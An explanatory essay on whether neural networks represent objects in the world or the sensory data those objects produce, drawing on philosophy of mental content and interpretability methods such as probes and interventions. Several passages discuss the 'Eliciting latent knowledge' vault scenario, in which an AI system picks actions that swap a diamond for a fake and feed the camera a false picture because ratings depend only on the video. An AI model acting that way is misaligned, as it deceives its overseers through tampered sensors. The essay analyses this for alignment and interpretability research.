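# Whether Neural Networks Represent Objects in the World or the Sensory Data Those Objects Produce

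## Objects, sensors, data and labels

A neural network is a computer program that learns a skill from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers train such networks to find tumours in scans, name the animals in photographs and sort true statements from false ones, and they name the outputs after the things themselves, such as "tumour", "terrier" and "true". But the network receives only numbers derived from what a scanner, a camera or a writer produced. It is an open question whether its concept of a tumour stands for the growth in the patient's body or for something nearer the input, such as a texture common in scans of sick patients or the outline that a radiologist would draw. Philosophers have a related dispute about what makes any inner state represent a distant thing. For neural networks, the question also matters in practice, because cameras and scanners break, owners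 replace them, and people sometimes sabotage them.

### From a diamond to an output

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building that protects a diamond from thieves. A camera watches the room, and an AI system operates a large collection of locks and other devices. The owner can watch the video but cannot follow everything the system does. Something may replace the diamond with a fake, or interfere with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond after the real one has gone. We can begin with a simpler version, in which engineers train one network to output "diamond present" or "diamond absent" for each picture from one camera.

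Light strikes the diamond and some of it bounces into the lens. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, describe what a typical digital camera does next. A grid of photodiodes behind the lens, usually one for each pixel, turns photons into electric charge. Photodiodes are semiconductor devices, and each lies under a single red, green or blue filter, so it records only one of its pixel's three colour values. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which means that two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates.

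The camera makes several other changes. Its chip subtracts the small signal that the sensor gives off even in total darkness, fills in dead pixels, and corrects for the weaker light near the edges. It estimates the colour of the lighting and divides it out. It adjusts colours and contrast to suit the manufacturer's taste, which can vary by market. Cameras for Asia and South America often have slightly more vivid settings than cameras for Europe and North America. Then it smooths away noise and compresses the result into a JPEG file. The file therefore depends on the camera as well as on the room, and a network that trains on such files can learn features of either.

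A program unpacks the file into a grid of numbers, which is the network's input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that these numbers pass through layers of simple processing nodes. Connections of varying strength, called weights, join each layer's nodes to those of the next. In an image network, the first layers may pick out edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces or objects. The network's *activations* are the values its nodes take for a particular picture. They change with every picture, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The last layer produces the output, here a score for "diamond present".

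The diamond is the *distal object*, the thing in the world that the concept is meant to stand for. Anything in the chain nearer the network's input, such as the light on the sensor, the charge, the pixels or the file, is a *proximal cause*. The *observation process* is everything that turns a state of the world into the data the network receives.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) expresses the same chain in symbols. A function α maps the state of the world, *w*, to the data, α(*w*). Splitting the network at a chosen layer gives an early part, *f*₁, which computes the activations, and a late part, *f*₂, which computes the output from them. The whole chain is then *f*₂(*f*₁(α(*w*))). Nobody can write α down for a real camera. For a network that reads handwritten digits, *w* would have to include the people with their pens,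 and α would have to cover the cameras and the digitising. The notation is still useful because it shows that the world affects the network only through α(*w*).

If a perfect fake produces exactly the same data as the real diamond, every activation and output will be the same too, whatever the network has learned. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that observations do not uniquely identify the physical state. It would therefore be unfair to expect a network to detect a perfect fake. The interesting cases are those where the data contain some sign of the difference, perhaps a flicker when the feed switches, or earlier frames in which someone approaches the pedestal with a bag. In those cases, a concept of the diamond and a concept of the diamond's picture can have different activations inside the network.

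### Where the labels come from

In *supervised training*, every example in the training data has a label. The training algorithm compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over a great many examples. The *labelling process* is whatever produces the labels, including human judgement and human mistakes. It is separate from the chain from diamond to file.

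It matters how the labels relate to the images. One owner might label the vault pictures by looking at them, while another might send a jeweller into the room. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish such cases by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. An outline that a radiologist draws around a brain tumour on a scan would change with the pixels, but a laboratory result from a biopsy would not. By this test, the first owner's labels are effects of the picture, while the jeweller's labels come from the diamond itself, without going through the camera.

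Castro and colleagues conclude that a model trained on the radiologist's outlines learns to replicate that particular manual annotation process, not to predict the true anatomy. Biopsies give better labels, but doctors order them only when a mole already looks suspicious, so a collection of biopsy labels leaves out the moles that look harmless. Similarly, if an owner sent in the jeweller only when the video looked odd, the labels would leave out the cases where a good fake sits in front of a working camera.

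People label most large datasets by looking at recordings of objects rather than at the objects themselves. The best-known example in computer vision is ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators built it. They entered the name of each class into several search engines and used the search term as the proposed label for every picture returned. Paid workers then looked at grids of these pictures and ticked the ones that contained an object of the class, without knowing what the other classes were. Each label therefore depends on a search engine's results and the majority judgement of people who saw only the photograph.

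The collection process affected the data. When Tsipras and colleagues had new annotators go through 10,000 of the images, more than a fifth contained objects from several ImageNet classes. In nearly a third of those, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the official label. Trained networks still predicted the official label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, images labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show the soldier's uniform more prominently, but the networks still favour the helmet. The networks must be using something in the data other than what people find salient, probably including regularities in how the images were collected.

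*Self-supervised training* uses no human labels. The algorithm hides part of the data, such as a patch of a picture or the next word of a text, and adjusts the weights until the network predicts the missing piece well. Developers first train today's general-purpose models on billions or trillions of examples of raw data, then refine them with labelled examples and human feedback. In the vault, a self-supervised network might predict the next frame of video, so its target is a proximal cause. Predicting frames well could still require the network to keep track of the diamond, for example while a guard stands in front of it.

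*Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) contrasted human vision, which effortlessly keeps track of things that are out of sight, with the recognition networks of that time, which labelled objects as well as people do but remained "largely tethered to the sensory input".

### Two readings of one label

The label "diamond present" fits both "there is a diamond in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond". As long as the camera works and nobody tampers with what it shows, both descriptions are true of the same pictures, so a network that has learned either one will score the same in training. The label also fits "light from something diamond-shaped reached the lens", which describes a step between the diamond and the image, and "a person watching the screen would say there is a diamond", which describes the labelling process.

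The readings lead to different results when the camera malfunctions. For example, it may repeat yesterday's last frame all night. A network with the concept "the camera shows a diamond" would then still be applying its concept correctly, but the owner would get no alarm if the diamond were stolen.

The owner may also replace the camera. This causes *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the data a network trained on and the data it later receives. Castro and colleagues distinguish changes in the things that images depict from changes in how the equipment records them, which they call *acquisition shift*. In their example, a tumour model trains on scans from a high-resolution research machine and is then used in clinics with weaker machines. The scans can look different even if the patients' anatomy is the same. Similarly, a network that relied on quirks of the old camera may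 fail with the new one even though the diamond has not moved.

Tampering is worse than a breakdown or a new camera, because those happen at times unrelated to the diamond. A thief hangs a photograph in front of the lens because they are about to take the diamond, so the reading becomes false just when the owner most needs it to be true.

### Information, use and pursuit

Discussions of whether a network "represents the object" often conflate three questions: what the network's internal states carry information about, which of that information its output depends on, and what a system built on the network would pursue. The answers can differ even for a single network.

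Researchers usually study the information in a network with a *probe*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure, which is to run a trained network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and train a second, much simpler classifier to predict a property from those activations alone. This classifier is usually linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If it does well on new inputs, the layer carries information about the property in a form that is easy to extract. But a flexible enough probe can memorise its training examples, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A small difference suggests that the probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn labels rather than from what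 the network represents.

Probes show that image networks carry information about cameras as well as about objects. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 of these networks, some supervised and some self-supervised. For networks that learn by matching pictures to captions, a linear probe could tell which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone, with accuracy above 80% in the better cases. The study also tested whether the camera's manufacturer could be predicted when 95% of each photograph was covered, so that the subject could not give it away. Accuracy among nine manufacturers was above 20% for all the caption-matching networks and above 30% for a few, compared with 11% for guessing. The signal is weak but clearly present, so a network can carry information about both the object and the sensory data.

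A successful probe doesn't establish that the network's output depends on the information the probe decodes, because the probe is trained afterward and isn't part of the network's own computation. Li and colleagues give an example in which the activations at a layer fall into two groups. The state of the world can be read from one group, but the later layers use only the other. A probe would succeed even though the output didn't depend on the information it decoded. Belinkov reports actual experiments in which probes recovered a property that didn't help with the network's original task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes between what can be decoded from activations and what the model goes on to use.

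To learn whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its nodes tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that node at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. This is good evidence that the node affects the output, but Barez and colleagues warn that such interventions may change several things at once and so do not necessarily reveal the mechanism.

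Below, *representation* means an internal state that carries information about something and helps produce the output. A successful probe shows only that the state carries the information. Showing that the state helps produce the output takes separate evidence, because a network can carry information that its output doesn't reflect. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' internal states often encode whether a statement is true even when the output is false. The vault network could likewise carry the information that someone has covered the lens and still output "diamond present".

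A network such as a classifier does not pursue anything unless it is part of a system that acts. In Christiano and colleagues' full scenario, the network takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate such videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

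Suppose one of those sequences would swap the diamond for a fake and feed the camera a false picture. The predictor has to account for this interference to predict the video correctly, so it carries and uses that information. The system may still select that sequence, because the rating is based on the video, which looks fine. The network then represents the distal object very well, but the system that contains it selects actions for the sensor reading they produce.

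More cameras and more careful raters would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour them, but they doubt these measures would work against a search that could also defeat the extra sensors. They would prefer to train the predictor to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. But the predictor might instead learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would give.

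## What makes an internal state stand for a distant object

Long before anyone trained a neural network on video, philosophers asked whether an internal state is about a distant object or only about the signals that object produces. Their examples were usually animals. A brain receives only what the senses pass on, yet we say that an animal sees a worm or hears a snake. The *distality problem* is to explain why a brain state should be about the worm itself and not about something nearer the senses.

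### The toad's worm detector

When an earthworm crawls into view, T5.2 cells in the toad's midbrain start to fire, and the toad snaps. Collier (2018) describes this circuit in *Seeing Past Causes*, drawing on work by the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert. Cells in the retina excite the T5.2 cells along one path and inhibit them along another, so the T5.2 cells fire most for a rectangle moving lengthwise, or for a moving square with sides no longer than 43% of the toad's snout width. Such objects are prey often enough for the circuit to be useful, but the circuit also responds to the red earthworm, which has the right shape but tastes bad.

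The firing could mean "worm", "prey", "small elongated thing moving lengthwise" or "worm-shaped pattern on the retina". Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that this list mixes two disputes. "Worm", "prey" and "elongated thing" all describe the same object in front of the toad, so choosing among them means deciding which of its properties the toad represents, which philosophers call the *vertical* problem. The pattern on the retina is a different object, and only the choice between it and the worm belongs to the distality problem. In the vault, choosing between a real diamond and a glass copy on the pedestal is a vertical problem, while choosing between a diamond and a picture of a diamond is a distality problem.

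### Causes and information

The simplest theory, that a state means whatever causes it, doesn't settle whether the firing means the worm, the light it reflects, the pattern on the retina or the signal in the optic nerve, because all of them cause it. The theory also makes mistakes impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Under this theory, the person's cat concept covers crumpled paper as well as cats, so they have made no error. Similarly, a vault network that output "diamond present" for a photograph of a diamond would be right by definition.

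Jerry Fodor tried to repair the causal theory with a condition called *asymmetric dependence*, which says that wrong causes trigger a state only because the right cause does, and not the other way round. Collier applies it to imaginary toads whose worms have all been brown. A worm-shaped thing of another colour would still make the cells fire, but a brown thing of another shape would not, so the firing is about shape and not colour. This test is useful for image classifiers. We can find out whether a network's "pickelhaube" output concerns the helmet or the soldier's uniform by editing one out of the image and keeping the other.

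Applied directly, however, the asymmetric dependence test seems to give the wrong answer about distance, because it favours the proximal cause over the distant object. A worm in total darkness causes no firing, while the right pattern of light causes firing even without a worm, so the worm's effect depends on the retinal pattern but not vice versa. Likewise, a diamond outside the camera's frame has no effect on the vault network, while the right pixels produce "diamond present" whatever their source.

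Other theories explain representation by information rather than causation. In a simple version, a state represents whatever it makes more probable. This is too broad, because the toad's neural firing also makes it more probable that the toad is awake. Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher therefore proposed, in slightly different forms, that a state represents the thing it has the strongest statistical dependence on.

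In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián object that an internal state normally depends most strongly on something nearer than the object it is supposed to represent. Neuroscientists usually say that a certain region of the human brain represents faces. Its activity depends on whether a face is present, but it normally depends even more closely on the activity of the neurons that relay the signal. By the strongest-dependence rule, the region would therefore represent other parts of the brain. Eliasmith tries to exclude anything within the system's own computations, but Artiga and Sebastián reply that light and "face-looking things" are outside the brain, so they would remain candidates for what the region represents.

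For an artificial network, part of this objection is a theorem. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the world *w* affects the activations *r* only through the data α(*w*). The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then guarantees that

I(*r*; *w*) ≤ I(*r*; α(*w*)),

where I is *mutual information*, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. However well we train the vault network, its activations can never carry more information about the vault than about the camera's file. A rule that always chose the strongest dependence could therefore never favour the diamond over the complete file.

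In Artiga and Sebastián's second example, a predator avoids bees but can't distinguish them from harmless droneflies. Suppose each kind of insect triggers the predator's "bee" state 60% of the time, and 60% of the insects are droneflies. The state then accompanies a dronefly more often than a bee. But if it meant "dronefly", we could not explain why the predator avoids these insects. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a theory of representation needs the notion of function, and may even have to use it in place of information.

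### What the state is for

Many philosophers understand a thing's function as the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that explain content through functions of this kind. These theories allow for error, because a state can have the function of indicating worms and sometimes fail to indicate them, just as a diseased heart can fail to pump.

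An internal state's function alone does not determine whether it represents a distant object or the sensory data that object produces. Toads benefited from responding to worms, but they did so by responding to patterns on the retina, so natural selection favoured both responses.

In Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. If that includes several links in one causal chain, the state represents the link that the system responds to by responding to the others. The toad responds to the object in front of it by responding to the retinal pattern, and not the reverse, so the firing represents the object. Neander thinks it means "small elongated thing moving lengthwise" rather than "prey", because the circuit is not sensitive to whether something is nutritious.

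Neander also states the asymmetry in terms of information: the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm doesn't carry information about the pattern. Peter Schulte objects to this version with an imagined insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads evolve to catch it only when it is red, because they need the potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, so the asymmetry seems to imply that the toad's internal state represents a hidden property instead of the visible colour, which Neander wanted to avoid. Garson counts this as a failure of Neander's solution as it stands, but argues that the choice between redness and potassium is a vertical problem, since both are properties of the insect. If that is right, the example doesn't undermine the asymmetry as a reason for choosing the insect over the retina.

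The potassium problem is serious for medical classifiers. Suppose a network learns from biopsy results to flag moles with ragged edges. We can say that it responds to the mole by responding to the pixels, but it is unclear whether its output means "ragged mole" or "cancer".

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its *consumers*. The content is the condition that explains how the consumers succeeded in the past. The toad's prey-catching system succeeded in feeding the toad only when there was food where the toad snapped. Patterns on the retina don't provide food, so the firing means something like "food there".

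Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives Millikan a good reply to the objection that the retinal pattern belongs in the explanation too, since toads also needed light in their eyes to catch anything. The reply is that we should take it as given that the signal has occurred and ask what else had to be true for the consumer to succeed. Once the cells have fired, success still requires a worm but no longer requires the retinal pattern.

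Millikan's theory has some odd consequences. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry recounts Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to look at red things, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the area is free of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would join them, so it is hard to believe that they were representing snorf at all.

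In the vault, the consumer might be a guard who stays at the desk whenever the network outputs "diamond present". Staying there serves its purpose only if the diamond is in place, so Millikan's approach favours the view that the output represents the diamond rather than the sensory data. But this holds only if a history of such successes helped shape the network. A network that engineers trained on labelled pictures and installed yesterday has no such history with the guard.

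### Several routes to one thing

Fred Dretske discussed a simpler creature than the toad. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to the low-oxygen water that suits them. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. We could say that the bacterium has misrepresented where the safe water is, or that its magnets correctly indicated the local magnetic field, which in this case didn't point toward safe water. Dretske concluded in 1986 that if a creature has only one way of detecting something, we have no principled way to choose between these descriptions.

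Dretske argued that a creature's inner state can stand for a distant object if the creature has several ways of detecting that object. Garson illustrates the argument with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either signal leads to the same inner state, so the state is about what the signals have in common, the snake, rather than the sight or the sound in particular. Dretske rejected the alternative that the state means "this sight or that sound" because an animal that learns can add further signals, such as a smell, so no fixed list gives the meaning.

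Barry Loewer objected that learning stops when the animal dies, so the list of signals it has learned to use is then complete. Garson answers that content should depend on function, and that the rat has a mechanism for responding to whatever signals it learns to use, but none with the function of responding to that particular list.

If the toad's circuit cannot recruit new signals, Dretske's 1986 account does not settle what it represents. The vault network did recruit signals during training, but it can add no more once engineers freeze the weights, so Loewer's objection applies well before the network is retired. Garson's answer helps only partly. The training algorithm's function was not to respond to any particular list of pixel patterns, but it recruited whatever signals predicted the label. What those signals have in common therefore depends on whether the labels came from the jeweller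 or from someone watching the screen.

Tyler Burge has a stricter requirement, *perceptual constancy*, which is the ability to track the same feature of the world while the stimulation it produces changes. A sheet of white paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room, and a tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you. According to de Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, Burge argues that only such constancies separate perception of the world from mere "registering of information". The bacterium has none, and its reaction to the magnetic field explains everything it does, so saying that it represents safe water adds nothing to the explanation. De Sá Pereira accepts this but thinks that constancies can themselves have biological functions. A tiger has to track a deer as distance and light change, and it will rarely catch one if it gets the deer's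 position wrong.

Schulte combines constancy with teleosemantics. He notes that the T5.2 cells fire for very different retinal patterns in different circumstances, so the common factor is the object outside. To rule out "retinal pattern one, or two, or three" as what the cells represent, he adds a rule that prefers the least disjunctive cause. Garson finds this rule ad hoc and regards constancy as a special case of Dretske's several routes, usually confined to a single sense.

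Constancy is still attractive for studying networks because researchers can test it by changing the lighting, viewpoint or camera and checking whether the response stays the same. A vault network that passed would not be responding to just one arrangement of pixels. But a good replica of the diamond would also look the same shape under different lighting and from different sides. Constancy is therefore evidence that a state tracks something in the room, but it doesn't show that the state tracks diamonds rather than things that look like them.

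### Perhaps there is no single answer

Some philosophers doubt that any of these theories can fix one exact content. In a discussion on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argued that the relations these theories rely on connect a mental state to undetached parts of cows as much as to cows. Ken Aizawa made a similar point about frogs. Representing moving black dots is a good way to catch flies, so the benefit of catching flies doesn't show that the frog represents them as flies. Dan Ryder replied that the most natural explanation of why a tracking system evolved is in terms of whole objects, not undetached parts. This seems a good reply to the cow example, but it is less clear that it answers Aizawa, since natural explanations of the frog's success involve both dots and flies.

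Collier accepts two contents for the toad's internal state. "Worm-shaped" explains how the toad's visual circuit processes its input, and "prey" explains why snapping is appropriate. Artiga warns against extending this approach too far. If a dragonfly's state meant "black, small, nutritious, unpoisoned mosquito", the theory would no longer resemble anything scientists say about dragonflies.

Indeterminacy about what a state represents is easier to accept in a network's early layers than in an output people rely on. A node that responds to edges might represent edges in the picture or edges in the room, and the difference may not matter much. For the output "diamond present", we can ask whether it would change if someone hung a photograph in front of the lens. This question has a definite answer for each network and photograph, even if we haven't settled what it takes for an output to mean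 something.

### Function in a trained network

Neural networks did not evolve, but few teleosemanticists think functions require evolution. Dretske appealed to learning, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that functions can arise through learning, design and stabilisation, as long as the internal states reliably guide successful behaviour. A network's states could therefore get their functions in several ways.

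The most obvious candidate is the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Training strengthens a connection because doing so lowers the loss, much as natural selection favours a trait for its effects. On this view, the vault network's output has the function of matching the labels, so it represents the diamond if the jeweller supplied them and the picture if the screen-watcher did. If the jeweller and the screen-watcher happened to give identical labels for the same pictures, and training was otherwise the same, the two networks would have identical weights and would behave identically when someone tampered with the camera. Awkwardly, a theory based on history could still assign them different contents.

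A self-supervised network that predicts video has the function, if it has one, of getting the next frame right. The toad responds to the worm by responding to a pattern on its retina, but this network would predict pixels by using an internal state that tracks the hidden diamond. Applied to the output, Neander's rule would imply that the state represents the pixels. But a part can have its own function within a larger system, as a heart valve does, and training kept this state because it tracked the diamond, so the state could still be about the diamond when the output is about the video.

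Engineers also select among networks by training many, testing them and discarding most. If they check the networks' answers against the actual contents of the vault, they keep the ones they do partly because those networks were right about the diamond. Testing on more pictures with the same kind of labels only favours what the loss already favoured.

Downstream use is the remaining candidate. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes upstream principles, which concern what causes a state, from downstream principles, which concern the processing and behaviour the state drives. Researchers apply downstream principles when they change an activation and observe the output, as they did with the node for pleased and displeased reviewers. Such experiments show what a state does now, whereas Millikan's theory concerns what its use achieved in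 the past.

In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, Swampman is physically identical to an ordinary person but has no evolutionary or personal past. If content requires the right history, and not just the right present use, Swampman's thoughts are about nothing, at least at first. The neural network equivalent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the vault network's weights. A network with those weights would guard the diamond equally well, so anyone deciding whether to trust it could ignore its history. This suggests that history is useful mainly as evidence about what a network is likely to have learned.

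*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) identifies another limit of teleosemantics. Because the theory presupposes a system already organised to use content, it can explain which content a state in that system has, but not how that organisation first arose.

### From words to the world

Language models are a hard case because they are trained on people's descriptions of things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the lists of numbers inside such a model could be about anything beyond language. They distinguish *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, from four other relations also called grounding. They argue that one of these, the connection between words and sensory representations, cannot solve the problem because it only connects one internal state to another.

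They imagine an implant that records everything its wearer senses and does over a lifetime. Even a model trained to predict these recordings from millions of people would receive only recordings, with no more direct access to the world than a model trained on text has. They conclude that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. For the vault, this means that extra cameras and microphones may help the network distinguish more situations, but cannot by themselves make its internal states stand for the diamond.

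Coelho Mollo and Millière think the combination described in the toad example does suffice. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which summarises the later, published version of their argument, internal states must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models meet both conditions, particularly those that developers refine with human feedback. That is plausible if raters check answers against the world and reward them for being correct, but if raters reward whatever sounds right to them, the same argument would suggest that the models' states stand for the raters' opinions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is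 still unsolved.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes another family of theories, on which a network represents a domain if relations among its activations mirror relations in that domain, as a map's distances mirror distances on the ground. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments on such mirroring, including one in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was given a few colour words with their numerical codes and then produced good codes for other colour words. But they note that many different systems of representations can be internally coherent, so something has to connect at least part of the structure to our world in particular.

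Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is more sceptical. Duede asks whether a network is a *fine-grained* model of its target, in which most parts correspond to identifiable aspects of the world, or a highly idealised one. An idealised model can still be useful. For example, physicists have correctly simulated the overall flow of liquids using points that hop around a grid, although real liquids contain no grid. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs represent real things but finds no good reason to think that the layers between them do so in fine detail.

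Duede discusses a network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms. Its creators saw that an early layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, and that later layers responded more to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes what it needs to show, since each layer is a mathematical transformation of the one before and may represent nothing beyond that transformation. Heat maps that highlight an eagle's beak and eyes are also weak evidence, because the network might be relying on something the map doesn't reveal. Because the computation is spread across the whole network, a small change in training can alter what every node contributes, so we shouldn't expect each node to have a stable meaning.

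These are strong objections to inferring meanings from pictures of a network's activity. They are weaker against experiments that change a specific activation and produce a specific, predictable change in the output. The meaning might also belong to a pattern across many nodes, which could persist even if no single node had a stable role. Duede's claim concerns what the evidence justified in 2023, and better experiments could change that. To test whether a state stands for a distant object, those experiments would have to vary the object and its traces separately.

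## Tests that separate the object from its traces, and their limit

An experiment that varies the diamond and its picture separately needs a definition of what it is testing for. Li and colleagues offer a definition that researchers can check. It uses two functions from their chain, α, which maps the world *W* to the data *X*, and *f*₁, which maps *X* to the activations *Z*. The chain's output is *Y*. The definition adds *M*, a simplified model of the world. If the network steers a robot vacuum cleaner, *W* might be a real living room and *M* the robot's position on a floor plan. For the vault, *M* needs only two values, "diamond" and "no diamond".

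### Two routes from the world to a model

We can get from the vault to the right value of *M* directly, by sending in the jeweller. Call this function φ₁. We can also go through the network: the camera records the room, the network computes its activations, and a function *g* reads a value of *M* from them. The layer contains a model of the world if both routes give the same value for every state of the world *w*:

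φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))).

Real networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so in practice researchers look for good approximate agreement.

Both φ₁ and *g* have to be simple. Usually *g* is a linear probe, and φ₁ is a judgement that a person can understand and make. If *g* could be any function, it might itself be a complete diamond detector, and its success would show only that the activations had kept the relevant information from the picture.

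Three further conditions deal with less obvious trivial cases. A model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the data *X*. If the diamond always made the same few pixels bright, a weighted sum of the pixels would reveal it, and we would learn nothing about what the network had computed from finding it in the activations. This can happen even with data that seem uninformative. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of some geography, so Li and colleagues want further checks before anyone describes the maps of the world inside language models as learned.

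A model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output *Y*. The vault classifier has to output "diamond present" or "diamond absent", so it is unsurprising if a probe finds that value in its last layers. The video predictor outputs pixels, so its task does not obviously require its activations to reveal a diamond hidden behind a guard.

A model is *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output, as the node for pleased and displeased reviewers determined the tone of the text. This condition rules out cases where a layer contains an excellent model that the later layers don't use. A model is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, which is realistic only for small artificial tasks.

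Even if *M* meets all these conditions, it could still represent the picture rather than the diamond. "The camera shows a diamond" is also a fact about the world, and recognising a diamond in a photograph is complicated enough that a weighted sum of pixels may not be sufficient. The two readings of the label agree on ordinary nights, so we need to test *M* on nights when they differ.

### Changing the trace or the object

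One test changes the trace and holds the object fixed. We leave the diamond in place, change the camera, the lighting or the compression, and see whether the output stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the requirement formally. Let *t* be something that should not matter, such as the choice of camera, and let *X*(*t*) be the data we would have received with that camera and everything else unchanged. A network *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to the camera if

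*f*(*X*(*t*)) = *f*(*X*(*t*′))

for any two cameras *t* and *t*′. In a similar test on text, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change how favourable a program thinks a review is.

Failing one of these tests shows that a network's output depends on the trace, but passing shows only that the output doesn't depend on the traces the testers varied. A network that always output "diamond present" would pass every version.

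Often nobody can repeat the same night with a different camera, so researchers must compare different nights. The right comparison depends on where the labels came from. If the jeweller supplied them, an invariant network's outputs should have the same distribution for both cameras among the nights with a diamond, and likewise among the nights without one. If people watching the screen supplied them, and a watcher who was readier to report a diamond happened to work with the newer camera, the outputs should have the same distribution for both cameras across all nights. Veitch and colleagues show that these requirements generally conflict, and that training a network to meet the wrong one can discard useful information. Meeting the right one still doesn't prove invariance, because the distributions can match even if changing the camera would change individual outputs, and an untried camera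 may affect the outputs differently.

The opposite test changes the object and holds a trace fixed. We remove the diamond and hang a photograph in front of the lens, so that the latest frame looks just as it did before. If the output is still "diamond present", the network may be relying on the picture, or the recording may contain no evidence of the swap. We could check by training a separate network to distinguish genuine recordings from faked ones. If it succeeds, the recordings contained evidence that the vault network failed to use.

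If the output changes to "diamond absent", the network responds to more than the diamond's appearance in the latest frame. But it might be responding to another trace, such as a flicker as the photograph drops into place. To check, we would need to produce the same flicker with the diamond still on its pedestal, and also try thefts that cause no flicker. The two tests are much more informative together than separately.

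### From decoding to use

Inputs and outputs alone do not show how a network gets its answers. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and that saying such a program had a model of the game would be unhelpful. We therefore need to look inside the network, usually starting with a probe.

Probes can recover properties that a network does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary text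 and 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when training started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so much of the information came from the pretrained vectors.

A probe can also reflect correlations in its own training data. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions, then examined it using pictures with an added artificial microscope lens, which the network had never seen in training. Its early layers registered the lens and its later layers filtered it out. Yet the linear probe gave the lens more importance the more often the lens appeared with melanoma in these pictures, as if the network had been relying on it. A method that considered all the candidate concepts together gave the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers.

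Language models show a similar gap between what a probe detects and what affects the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions. They split the activations at one layer into thousands of features, then ranked the features by their weight in a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The truth probe therefore picked up some information that the model used and a good deal that had little effect on its answers.

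We should be equally careful with failed probes. Barez and colleagues note that low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

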